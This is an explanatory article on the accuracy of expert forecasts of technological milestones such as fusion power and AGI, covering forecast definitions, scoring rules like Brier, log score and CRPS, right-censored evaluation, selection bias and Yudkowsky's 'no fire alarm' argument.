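# How well experts predict technological milestones, and whether AI timelines become clearer near arrival

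## What a milestone forecast is and what "clearer near arrival" could mean

Technological forecasting means estimating when, or whether, people will reach a technical goal, such as a fusion plant that feeds the electricity grid, a computer that takes dictation, or an AI system that can do most human work. Researchers have put dates on such goals since at least the 1950s. Many of those dates have now passed, so researchers can check whether forecasts were more accurate when the event was closer.

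Fusion researchers have mostly erred by predicting dates that were too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first international conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, would produce useful electricity by 1975. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported that some scientists thought him highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative. Fusion still does not power any grid, but in September 2026 the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the largest American fusion company, told G20 representatives that it could start to in the early 2030s, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026).

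AI forecasters have recently erred the other way. A 2022 tournament asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university mathematicians. Superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) gave a win by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions by the criteria they use for students, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

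### The parts of a forecast

A milestone is a stated technical achievement whose arrival people can date. A forecast of one needs an event, a definition exact enough to settle whether the event has happened, and a date or a probability. Its lead time is the number of years from when the forecast is made to the date it gives or, once the event has happened, to the date of the event. Bhabha's lead time in 1955 was twenty years. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that a reporter asked him again at the next conference, a couple of years later, how long the work would take. "Twenty minus two," he said. His date was unchanged, so his lead time was two years shorter. If he had said "twenty" again, he would have seemed to repeat his forecast while moving the date two years later. The years-away figure is the number of years that experts say remain, and much of the dispute about expert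 forecasts concerns whether it falls as time passes.

The definition causes the most trouble. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found some old forecasts that anyone could check, such as one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but he could not judge others. For a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, he asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count.

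A milestone that seems precisely defined can still cover several different events. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, asked when a *publicly available* language model would win Olympiad gold. DeepMind's July 2025 result did not meet that condition at the time, because the company still planned to give the system to trusted testers before its paying subscribers. A forecaster could therefore be right about when a model would win gold but wrong about when a publicly available one would, with the same view of how fast AI was improving.

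A forecast that gives a single year, like Bhabha's 1975, is easy to remember but hard to interpret, since the speaker may mean the earliest possible date, the most likely one or a date by which the event is nearly certain. A range is more informative if it comes with a percentage showing how likely the date is to fall within it. Alongside qumeric's *AI wins IOI gold medal* (2022), a question about a programming contest, Metaculus listed a forecast for the first perfect AI score in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. The median was March 2028, with bounds of April 2026 and September 2034. The later bound is more than six years from the median, and the earlier one is less than two. Ranges are normally lopsided in this way because an event that has not happened yet cannot come earlier than the present, but it can be delayed almost without limit.

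The next form of forecast is the probability that a milestone arrives by a stated year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives its forecast in its title and was written for a panel of judges whose own probabilities ran from about 10% to about 45%. A forecaster who gives this probability for every year also supplies the single year and the range, since the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Someone with a median of 2050 can also give a 15% probability to arrival in the next six years without contradiction, which headlines about "AGI in 2050" tend to leave out.

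The last form of forecast is that the milestone will never arrive. Taken literally, the old joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be is a forecast of this kind. It would be refuted if fusion power arrived, but no date can confirm it because fusion power could still arrive later.

### AGI and transformative AI

Two AI milestones matter most to the dispute over timelines, and neither has an agreed definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than its capabilities, and that effect must be on the scale of the industrial revolution.

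Definitions of AGI and transformative AI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The judges behind the 2043 forecast used a definition stricter on cost, requiring AI that people can train quickly and affordably to do nearly all valuable tasks for about what a human would charge or less. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. The RAND review traces the usual definition of transformative AI to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers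 often express this as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

These choices move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two dates are 69 years apart, although the second milestone might be expected to follow quickly from the first. Part of the gap may reflect a real belief that adoption will be slow, as it was with electricity in American factories, where productivity gains trailed the first installations by two to four decades. Part of it is probably an effect of wording, because framing a question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

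The RAND review distinguishes three events that people conflate: a capable system first exists, firms adopt it widely, and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right. Comparing forecasts across years or groups first requires checking that they concern the same event.

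### Bias, overconfidence and lack of discrimination

A forecaster can fail in three separate ways, and the difference matters because each calls for a different repair.

Bias is a tendency for forecast dates to be too early or too late on average. For example, if an agency forecasts dates for ten milestones and nine of them arrive later than predicted, by six years on average, its forecasts are biased early.

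Forecasters are overconfident when they give ranges too narrow for what they know. For example, an engineer gives ten ranges and claims 80% confidence in each, but only four of the ten events fall inside, when about eight should have.

Forecasts lack discrimination when they don't give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty milestones a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and six arrive. The 30% matched the share that arrived, but it didn't help identify which six would.

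The forecaster in the last example is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the things given a 70% probability happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination. Readers can correct a known bias by shifting the dates and known overconfidence by widening the ranges, but they can't correct a lack of discrimination, because the forecast contains no information to recover.

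Forecasters can also be biased in different directions on different subjects. The tournament participants who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. By contrast, *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries have stayed too pessimistic.

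A single miss seldom shows which fault caused it. Events that a well-calibrated person rates at 2.3% happen about once in every 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that any forecaster was at fault. Identifying the fault takes many forecasts, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same underlying trend.

### Four senses of "clearer"

The claim that timelines become clearer near arrival could mean any of four things.

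"Clearer near arrival" could mean that forecast errors shrink, so that forecasts made two years before the event miss by less than those made twenty years before. Some of this shrinkage would happen even if forecasters learned nothing new. Two years before an event, any future date a forecaster names can be at most two years too early, though it can still be decades too late. A fall in average error therefore shows insight only if it is larger than the passage of time alone would produce.

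"Clearer near arrival" could mean that a forecaster's own range narrows. The philosopher Toby Ord gives transformative AI an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. On Metaculus' question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, the middle half of the forecasts ran from June 2025 to August 2026, a span of fourteen months. Only fifteen people had taken part, and a middle half is always narrower than an 80% range, but the difference is far too large to be explained by that. A forecaster can also have a wide range and a definite central guess. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord argues for broad timelines and also thinks that transformative AI is likely a decade away.

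"Clearer" could also mean that experts come to agree. This is different from the previous sense, each expert's own uncertainty, because ten experts may each be sure of a different year, or may all share the same very wide range. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Fusion specialists remain split too. Company heads speak of the early 2030s, but the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated in January 2026) disputes that commercial fusion will arrive within 10 to 20 years.

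Or it could mean that observers can tell a near arrival from a far one, which is discrimination applied to time. This sense matters most to anyone who hopes for a warning. It is also the hardest to test, because a sign that precedes arrivals is useful only if it appears less often when no arrival follows. DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard at the 2024 Olympiad, with 28 points, a year before the gold medal, and in hindsight that looks like an obvious signal. But fusion has also had celebrated advances, and no power plant followed within a year. A study that covers only technologies that did arrive will turn up many warning signs, but it can't show how often the same signs mislead.

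Forecasts can become clearer in one of these senses but not in others. In 2022 both groups in the tournament gave Olympiad gold less than a 10% chance, so they broadly agreed but were wrong. Forecasters can also narrow their ranges around a wrong date. Error can even fall to zero without any gain in knowledge. For example, a person who says "twenty years" every year of a long career would be exactly right once, twenty years before the event.

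### Three views of the matter

The *short-notice view* holds that expert dates carry little information until a milestone is close, because the evidence needed to date it does not exist while some of the obstacles are still undiscovered. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) argues that there is not enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. This supports only part of the view, since deep uncertainty today is compatible with clarity some years before the event. If the short-notice view is right, errors should be large and in both directions, barely improve for most of the wait, and drop abruptly at the end. Many forecasts made only a few years ahead should give dates that are far too late.

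The *trend view* holds that some measurable quantity, such as a cost or a test score, often changes regularly enough that people can extrapolate it to the level the milestone requires. On this view, people who follow the trend get years of warning, and those who trust their impressions do worse. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules used as baselines for skill, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that both rules benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that did not happen. On energy costs, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) cites work by Meng and colleagues in which projections from past cost declines outperformed expert judgement. If the trend view is right, forecasts should miss in no fixed direction,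 and the errors should shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining. Someone who misjudges the pace by a fifth will be wrong by about four years when the milestone is twenty years away, and by about one year when it is five years away. All of this depends on knowing what level the milestone requires, which is clear for a battery price but far from clear for AGI.

The *receding-date view* holds that experts keep saying a milestone is about the same number of years away, so the expected date moves back as time passes. On this view, the figure reflects what is comfortable to promise more than any measurement of the work left. In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) gives a harsher version, based on sixty years in the field. He wrote that when the fusion programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and after thirty years it was thirty years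 away. For AI, Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, though the data were limited. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) found in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* that the published figures for fusion rose and later fell, which counts against a literal reading of the receding-date view.

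The receding-date view implies that experts' forecasts are too early at first and too late near arrival, though people usually take it to mean that experts are always too early. Suppose experts say "twenty years" every year. Forty years before the event, their forecast is twenty years too early, and two years before it, eighteen years too late. Readers cannot tell from the forecast alone which kind of error it contains. For a milestone that has not arrived, such as fusion power, only the early errors are visible so far.

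## How to score predicted dates

Suppose that in 2016 an expert gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2020, a 50% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2040, and that it arrived in 2022. The expert's median date was four years too late, but the range from 2020 to 2040 included the actual date. Whether the forecast counts as a success depends on the scoring method.

Some scores need a probability for every date, but experts rarely give more than three. A scorer can fill the gaps by drawing straight lines between the stated points, starting from zero in 2016, and spreading the last 10% evenly over 2040 to 2060. If each year is treated as a single point in time, these assumptions imply that the expert saw a 23% chance of arrival by 2022 and a 37% chance by 2024.

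### The date and the range

The date error is the gap between the forecast date and the actual one. The expert's median date was 2026, which was four years too late, so the error is four years. A few very late possibilities pull the expert's mean date to 2029, and using the mean makes the error about seven years.

The median is the right date to use here, because people minimise their expected date error by naming their median. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated 10,000 products that each fail after some months, and five forecasters who predict when. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly, so a sound score had to rank her first. Another had the same information but systematically predicted failures too early. When the forecasters gave medians, the average error ranked the best forecaster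 first. When they gave means, the one who predicted too early scored better than she did. If a survey asks only for "your best guess", we can't tell whether people gave their median or their mean.

The expert's 80% range, 2020 to 2040, contained the actual date. A single success shows little, because a range from 2017 to 2100 would also have contained the date. Interval coverage, the share of an expert's ranges that contain the actual date, is informative only over many forecasts.

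Coverage alone would favour people who give very wide ranges, so statisticians also use an interval score that penalises width. For an 80% range, the score is a tenth of the width in years, plus the number of years by which the event fell outside the range. Lower scores are better. The expert's range is 20 years wide and contained the event, so it scores 2. A range from 2021 to 2031 would have scored 1. If the event had come in 2045, five years after the expert's range ended, the expert would have scored 7.

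### The Brier score and what makes a score proper

The Brier score measures how far a predicted probability was from what happened by a chosen checkpoint year. It is (p − y)², where p is the expert's probability that the event happens by that year, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Scorers average it over many forecasts, and lower is better. An expert's score varies a great deal with the checkpoint year.

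| Checkpoint | Probability of arrival by then | Arrived? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2024 | 37% | Yes | 0.40 |
| 2026 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2040 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

Someone who wanted to praise the expert could pick 2020, and a critic could pick 2024. Scorers should therefore choose the checkpoint before they look at the outcomes, or use several checkpoints.

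How scorers fill the gaps between stated probabilities also matters. Levermore (2023) scored a 2016 survey of AI researchers and got 0.21, using each task's nearest earlier stated probability instead of drawing a line between the points. In the invented forecast, that method would lower the probability for 2024 from 37% to 10% and roughly double the penalty, from 0.40 to 0.81. Levermore acknowledges that this rounding is unfair to the experts. For comparison, he notes that always answering 50% scores 0.25 and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

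A checkpoint also needs a yes-or-no answer, which some forecasts don't allow. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had ten senior US Army scientists grade 81 forecasts about 2020. The graders could give partial credit, for example to a technology that performed one of two predicted functions, so half-right forecasts didn't count as failures. But they often had to guess what a vague forecast meant, and a grader who knows how things turned out may guess generously.

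Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes the Brier score strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and as strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25, and saying zero would worsen it to 0.30.

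Scoring forecasts by the gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it, can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives this as an example of an improper rule. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, her expected gap is 0.42 if she says 30% and 0.30 if she says zero. She would get her best expected score by giving 0% to every event she thinks is less than 50% likely. Counting how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but someone who says 99% scores the same as someone who says 51%.

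### Scoring the whole forecast

Two widely used scores don't need a checkpoint. The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln f(T), where T is the actual date and f(T) is the probability per year that the forecaster assigned to that date. The expert had spread 40% over the six years from 2020 to 2026, or about 6.7% a year, so the log score is −ln(0.40/6) = 2.71. If the expert had put twice as much probability on 2022, the score would have fallen to 2.01.

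The log score depends only on the probability given to the date that came true and, as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) notes, ignores the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. If a milestone arrives in 2022, two people who each put 6.7% on that year get the same score, even if one put the rest on 2023 and the other put the rest on 2100. Anyone who gave 2022 no probability gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset.

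The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes into account how far the predicted dates are from the actual date, T. It is the integral over time of (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})², where F(t) is the predicted probability of arrival by date t, and 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The squared gap at any single date is the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?" Integrating these scores over time gives a result in years.

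For the invented forecast, the sum has three parts. Before 2022 the right answer was "no" and the expert's probabilities were low, so those years add only 0.07. From 2022 to 2026 the right answer was "yes" and the expert's probability rose from 23% to 50%, so the gap shrank from 0.767 to 0.5. When a gap moves steadily from a to b, its squares add up to the length of the period times (a² + ab + b²)/3, which here gives 1.63. The years after 2026 add 1.51 because the expert still allowed for much later dates. The total is 3.21 years.

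A completely certain forecast of 2026 would have scored 4 on the CRPS, the same as its date error, so admitting uncertainty improved the expert's score by about 0.8 of a year. Someone certain of 2023 would have scored 1 on the CRPS and infinity on the log score. The CRPS is usually the better choice for milestones, where being a year out is a small mistake. The log score is better for identifying forecasters who rule out things that then happen. Both are strictly proper, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains.

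### Events that have not happened

Now suppose it is 2026 and the milestone has not arrived. Statisticians call such an event right-censored, meaning they know its date is later than 2026 but not how much later. They can still test part of the forecast, because it gave a 50% chance of arrival by now.

Stopping the integral at the evaluation year, C, fixes the CRPS. The milestone had not arrived by 2026, so the score is the integral of F(t)² from 2016 to 2026, which is 0.63. The log score becomes −ln(1 − F(C)), where 1 − F(C) is the predicted probability of arrival after C. The expert gave that a 50% chance and scores −ln(0.5) = 0.69. A colleague who had given a 90% chance of arrival by 2026 would score 2.30.

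The integral must stop at C for every forecast, including forecasts of events that have already happened. If the milestone came in 2022 and the evaluation takes place in 2026, the expert's score is 1.70, not 3.21. *Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a version that stopped the integral only for events that had not happened, and called it proper. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, report that later work showed it is not always proper.

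Forecasters could exploit the 2018 version of the score. Suppose the expert moved the 50% probability she had placed after 2026 to the day after the evaluation. If the event had not happened by then, her score would be unchanged, since nothing after 2026 counts. If the event had come in 2022, her score would improve from 3.21 to 1.70. So she would gain by giving earlier dates than she believed. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, this score ranked the forecaster who was always too early above the best one.

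Medians and ranges can also be scored early by counting any date after C as C, but means cannot. Two experts might agree on every probability up to 2026, but if the event hasn't happened by then, one expects it in 2027 and the other in 2100. Their means differ by decades, and no evidence available in 2026 could favour either. For the same reason, a good score in 2026 is not evidence that an expert's probabilities for the 2040s are good.

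The choice of C can also change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. In the same simulation, one forecaster had excellent information but predicted failures too late, and another had less information but used it correctly. Lower scores are better, and the late forecaster scored 0.38 against the other's 0.44 with a six-month cut-off, but did slightly worse with a twelve-month cut-off, at 0.94 against 0.92. It's therefore safer to report results for several values of C.

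All of this assumes a single evaluation date that doesn't depend on the outcomes. For cases where scorers stop following different milestones at different times, Jonkers and colleagues propose averaging the score over the possible stopping dates. Their method requires that the stopping date carry no hidden information about when the event will come. A research group that stops tracking a milestone because it looks hopeless would violate that condition.

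Some experts answer "never". If a full forecast gives "never" a 20% chance, F(t) levels off at 80%, because the remaining 20% isn't assigned to any date. If the event then happens, the gap stays at 0.2 forever and the full CRPS is infinite. Stopping the CRPS calculation at C fixes this. The log score needs no change, because 1 − F(C) already includes both "never" and "later than C". An expert who is certain of "never" has a perfect CRPS of zero until the event happens, after which the score grows by one each year.

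Surveys that drop the "never" answers make a group look more optimistic than it is. If five experts answer 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and "never", the median is 2045. Without the last answer it is 2040.

### The selection trap

Many reviews of old forecasts avoid these complications by scoring only the cases that look settled. The two ways to do this produce opposite errors. The table shows four invented forecasts from 2016, with the actual dates that a scorer will eventually know.

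| Milestone | Expert's date | Actual date | Expert's error | Forecast date passed by 2026? | Arrived by 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2020 | 2020 | None | Yes | Yes |
| X | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years too early | Yes | No |
| Y | 2030 | 2020 | 10 years too late | No | Yes |
| Z | 2030 | 2030 | None | No | No |

The experts have no bias across all four milestones. But someone who in 2026 scores only the forecasts whose dates have passed will use W and X. Those forecasts are five years too early on average, so the experts look too optimistic, although in 2026 the scorer would know only that X was at least six years too early. Someone who scores only the milestones that have arrived will use W and Y, whose forecasts are five years too late on average, so the same experts look too pessimistic. Someone who requires both conditions will use only W and find no error in the experts' forecasts.

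Choosing forecasts by the date they predict makes experts look optimistic because the earliest dates in any collection include more than their share of errors on the early side, just as the highest bids at an auction include more than their share of overestimates. This bias does not affect forecasters who make the best possible use of their information and allow for their own errors. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that sorting their forecasts by what was predicted does not bias the evaluation, but sorting by what happened can make even an ideal forecaster look bad.

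Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which one forecaster made the best possible predictions and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of them. Over all 10,000 cases, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. When they scored only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Taggart and colleagues got a similar result for dates. When they stopped their simulation after four months and scored only the 21% of products that had already failed, the forecaster who always predicted failure too early scored better than the best forecaster.

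A study confined to technologies that exist will favour people who say that everything is coming soon, because it leaves out their false alarms. The press does something similar after a crisis. Lerch and colleagues note that reporters treated economists who had predicted the crash of 2007–08 as better forecasters in general.

The remedy is to score every forecast that a group made at a given time, using methods for right-censored events. Few reviews of AI forecasts have done so. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small panel of experts what the field should work on, and the panel ranked checking forecasts that were still partly unresolved among the highest priorities.

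### Baselines and questions that resolve together

A CRPS of 1.70 years is hard to judge by itself, because it would be poor for a forecast about next year's election but excellent for one about fusion. Scorers therefore compare it with the score of a simple baseline rule. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. It is 100% for a perfect forecast, zero for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

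The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose the baseline for the invented forecast spreads the probability evenly over the forty years from 2016. Measured up to 2026, this baseline scores 2.61, so the expert's skill is 35%. A baseline spread over twenty years scores 1.63, which makes the expert's skill −4%. Weather forecasters can choose a baseline more easily because they have decades of records showing how often it usually rains in a given week. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) recommends comparing forecasts with both those records and freely available alternatives. A milestone happens only once, so it has no such record, and scorers should try several baselines.

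One way around the problem is to build baselines from the experts' own answers. Levermore recalculated the survey's score as if the experts had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and again as if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. This tests for bias, because biased experts would have scored better with shifted dates. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.31. Shuffling tests for discrimination, since it keeps the experts' general view of the pace of progress but removes any knowledge of which task would come first. He shuffled only once, though, and a few hundred shuffles would show how often randomly assigned forecasts score as well as the experts' actual ones.

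Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) notes. So it is better to rank forecasters by their average score and use the skill score only to describe how large the difference is.

A harder problem is that milestones in one field don't arrive independently. Levermore judged that 10 of the survey's 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023. Five of those probably owe a great deal to a single advance, the large language model: answering factual questions, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, writing good Python code, and explaining a game-playing system's moves. An expert's single judgement about that advance would therefore have made all five predictions right or all five wrong.

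Correlation between questions can greatly reduce the evidence they provide. If n questions have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty questions with an average correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about 4.4 independent questions. Correlation can also make good forecasters look badly calibrated. Suppose thirty milestones all depend on the same breakthrough, which has a 30% chance of arriving by the checkpoint. An expert who gives each milestone a 30% chance is exactly right, but the scorer will find that either all thirty happened or none did.

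Scorers can reduce this problem by grouping related questions and treating each group as one observation. Taggart and colleagues did this for flood forecasts at eight places in one river catchment. They averaged the eight scores each time the weather bureau issued a forecast, which left 665 comparisons instead of 5,320. They then used a test that allowed for similarity between successive forecasts. Grouping AI milestones takes more judgement, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the same breakthrough will make possible.

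### Tests for whether forecasts become clearer

All the scores so far compare a forecast with an outcome. The claim that dates become clearer near arrival is about a series of forecasts made over many years, and researchers can test some versions of it before the event happens.

The natural way to test whether predicted dates keep receding is to plot the predicted number of years remaining against the year of the prediction and fit a straight line. If experts hold to the same date, the number falls by one each year and the slope is −1. If they always predict the same number of years, the slope is 0. Turchi's complaint about fusion in Physics Today amounts to a slope of +1, with the predicted date moving two years later for every year that passes. At a slope of −0.5, experts who start at twenty years away will reach zero after forty years. Takeda and colleagues ran this test on fusion and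 found slopes of −0.25 for a demonstration plant and −0.43 for a commercial one, neither significantly different from zero.

Sensible experts can produce a slope near zero, so such a slope does not prove that they are fooling themselves. In 2016 the invented forecast had a median ten years away. Suppose 2026 arrives without the milestone or any other relevant news. The expert must discard the half of the probability that lay on earlier dates, and the median of what remains is late 2034, nearly nine years away. The median wait has fallen by only 1.25 years in ten, a slope of about −0.13, even though the expert correctly took account of the only news, that the event had not happened. A radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years is an extreme case, because its median remaining life is twenty years in every year until it decays.

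The selection trap applies here too, because if the milestone had arrived in 2018 or 2022, the series would have ended early and nobody would be asking why the date kept moving. A fair test compares the slope with the slope that the experts' earlier probabilities imply. Where only single estimates survive, without probabilities, as in most old forecasts, a slope near −1 is good evidence of a stable date, but a slope near 0 is only weak evidence of bad judgement.

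Once the event has happened, researchers can also check whether errors shrank as it approached. They can measure each error in years (absolute error) or as a fraction of the time that remained when the prediction was made (relative error). If experts always misjudge the pace by the same fraction, their absolute error shrinks as the event approaches, but their relative error stays the same. A fall in relative error is therefore stronger evidence than a fall in absolute error that the experts learned something.

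Measuring error relative to lead time also has problems. Kott and Perconti describe a rule from Fye and colleagues that counts a forecast as successful if the event comes within 30% of the lead time before or after the forecast date. The invented forecast had a lead time of ten years, so the event had to come between 2023 and 2029, and 2022 counts as a failure. For a forecast two years ahead, the window is only about seven months each way, narrower than the rounding in most forecasts. The rule also treats early and late errors differently. If an expert says five years and the event takes twenty, the error is 300% of the forecast lead time, but if the expert says twenty and it takes five, the error is only 75%. Using the ratio of the forecast and actual lead times would give an error of a factor of four in both cases.

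Even without knowing the right probability, we can also test whether people revise their probabilities sensibly. Rational forecasters cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction, because if they expected to be more confident next year, they should be more confident now. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to test language models by checking whether their starting probability predicts which way they will revise it.

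Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that for a rational forecaster, the expected sum of squared changes in a probability p equals the expected fall in uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Their example is the chance that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, so the squared change is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the squared changes sum to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

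The same calculation works for the invented milestone. In 2016 the expert gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2026, including a 10% chance of arrival by 2020. If the event came by 2020, the probability of arrival by 2026 would rise to 100%. If it didn't, the probability would fall to 44%, because the chance of arrival before 2020 would be gone. The expected squared change is 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.056² = 0.028, and the expected fall in p(1 − p) is also 0.028. The slow decline in the more likely case is rational because the small chance of a large jump balances it.

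People who often change their minds without becoming more certain break the rule. If a forecaster goes from 30% to 60% and back twice, the squared changes add up to 0.36, but the uncertainty has not fallen. Augenblick and Rabin applied the rule to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. In a large sports betting market, price movement came close to matching the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

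The test has limits that matter for AI timelines. A single series of revisions rarely proves that a forecaster is irrational. For a question that starts at 50%, the squared changes would have to add up to more than 2.69 before the test could rule out a rational forecaster with 95% confidence. Large random errors in the recorded probabilities also add movement unrelated to beliefs. If experts report only an expected date instead of probabilities, rationality requires the expected squared changes in that date to equal the expected fall in its variance, which can't be calculated if the survey didn't ask about uncertainty. Experts whose mean date for AGI moves from 2060 to 2040 in three years may be overreacting, or they may have been very unsure to begin with, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

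## The view that forecasts say little until shortly before arrival

The best-known statement of this view is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and planned to start once it was visibly close. Yudkowsky thought they would wait until it was too late. He left open whether AGI was near, and argued that the situation would look much the same to almost everyone whether it was near or distant.

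### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argued that important technologies have very often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to the scientists closest to them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years off, but he and his brother flew in 1903. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw one three years later.

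Yudkowsky's explanation was that people who say "fifty years" usually mean they don't see how to achieve the milestone. That can be true fifty years before the event or two years before it, and it feels the same to them either way. If he is right, the impression that AGI is far away is hardly evidence that it is far away.

Most forecasters also know less than the people who will make the breakthrough. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed group in the world knows, but outsiders estimate it from what they know. Yudkowsky accepted that Fermi no longer had doubts three months before his reactor ran, because Fermi was following all the work by then. A physicist without that access could still have thought a reactor was fifty years away.

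Researchers also tend to judge how far away a milestone is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a graduate student today could do in a week anything the whole field could do then with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But people at the frontier always work on what is barely possible, so their work will feel hard until the milestone arrives.

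Yudkowsky also doubted that confident long-range forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%, and a paper from around then reported 70%. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to say what AI could not do within two years.

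This last argument is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky asked the panel for the *least* impressive thing, which required them to identify the exact limit of what would be possible. People can be unsure of that limit and still be sure that something is far beyond it. A running coach, for example, may not know what time a beginner will run next spring but can rule out a world record.

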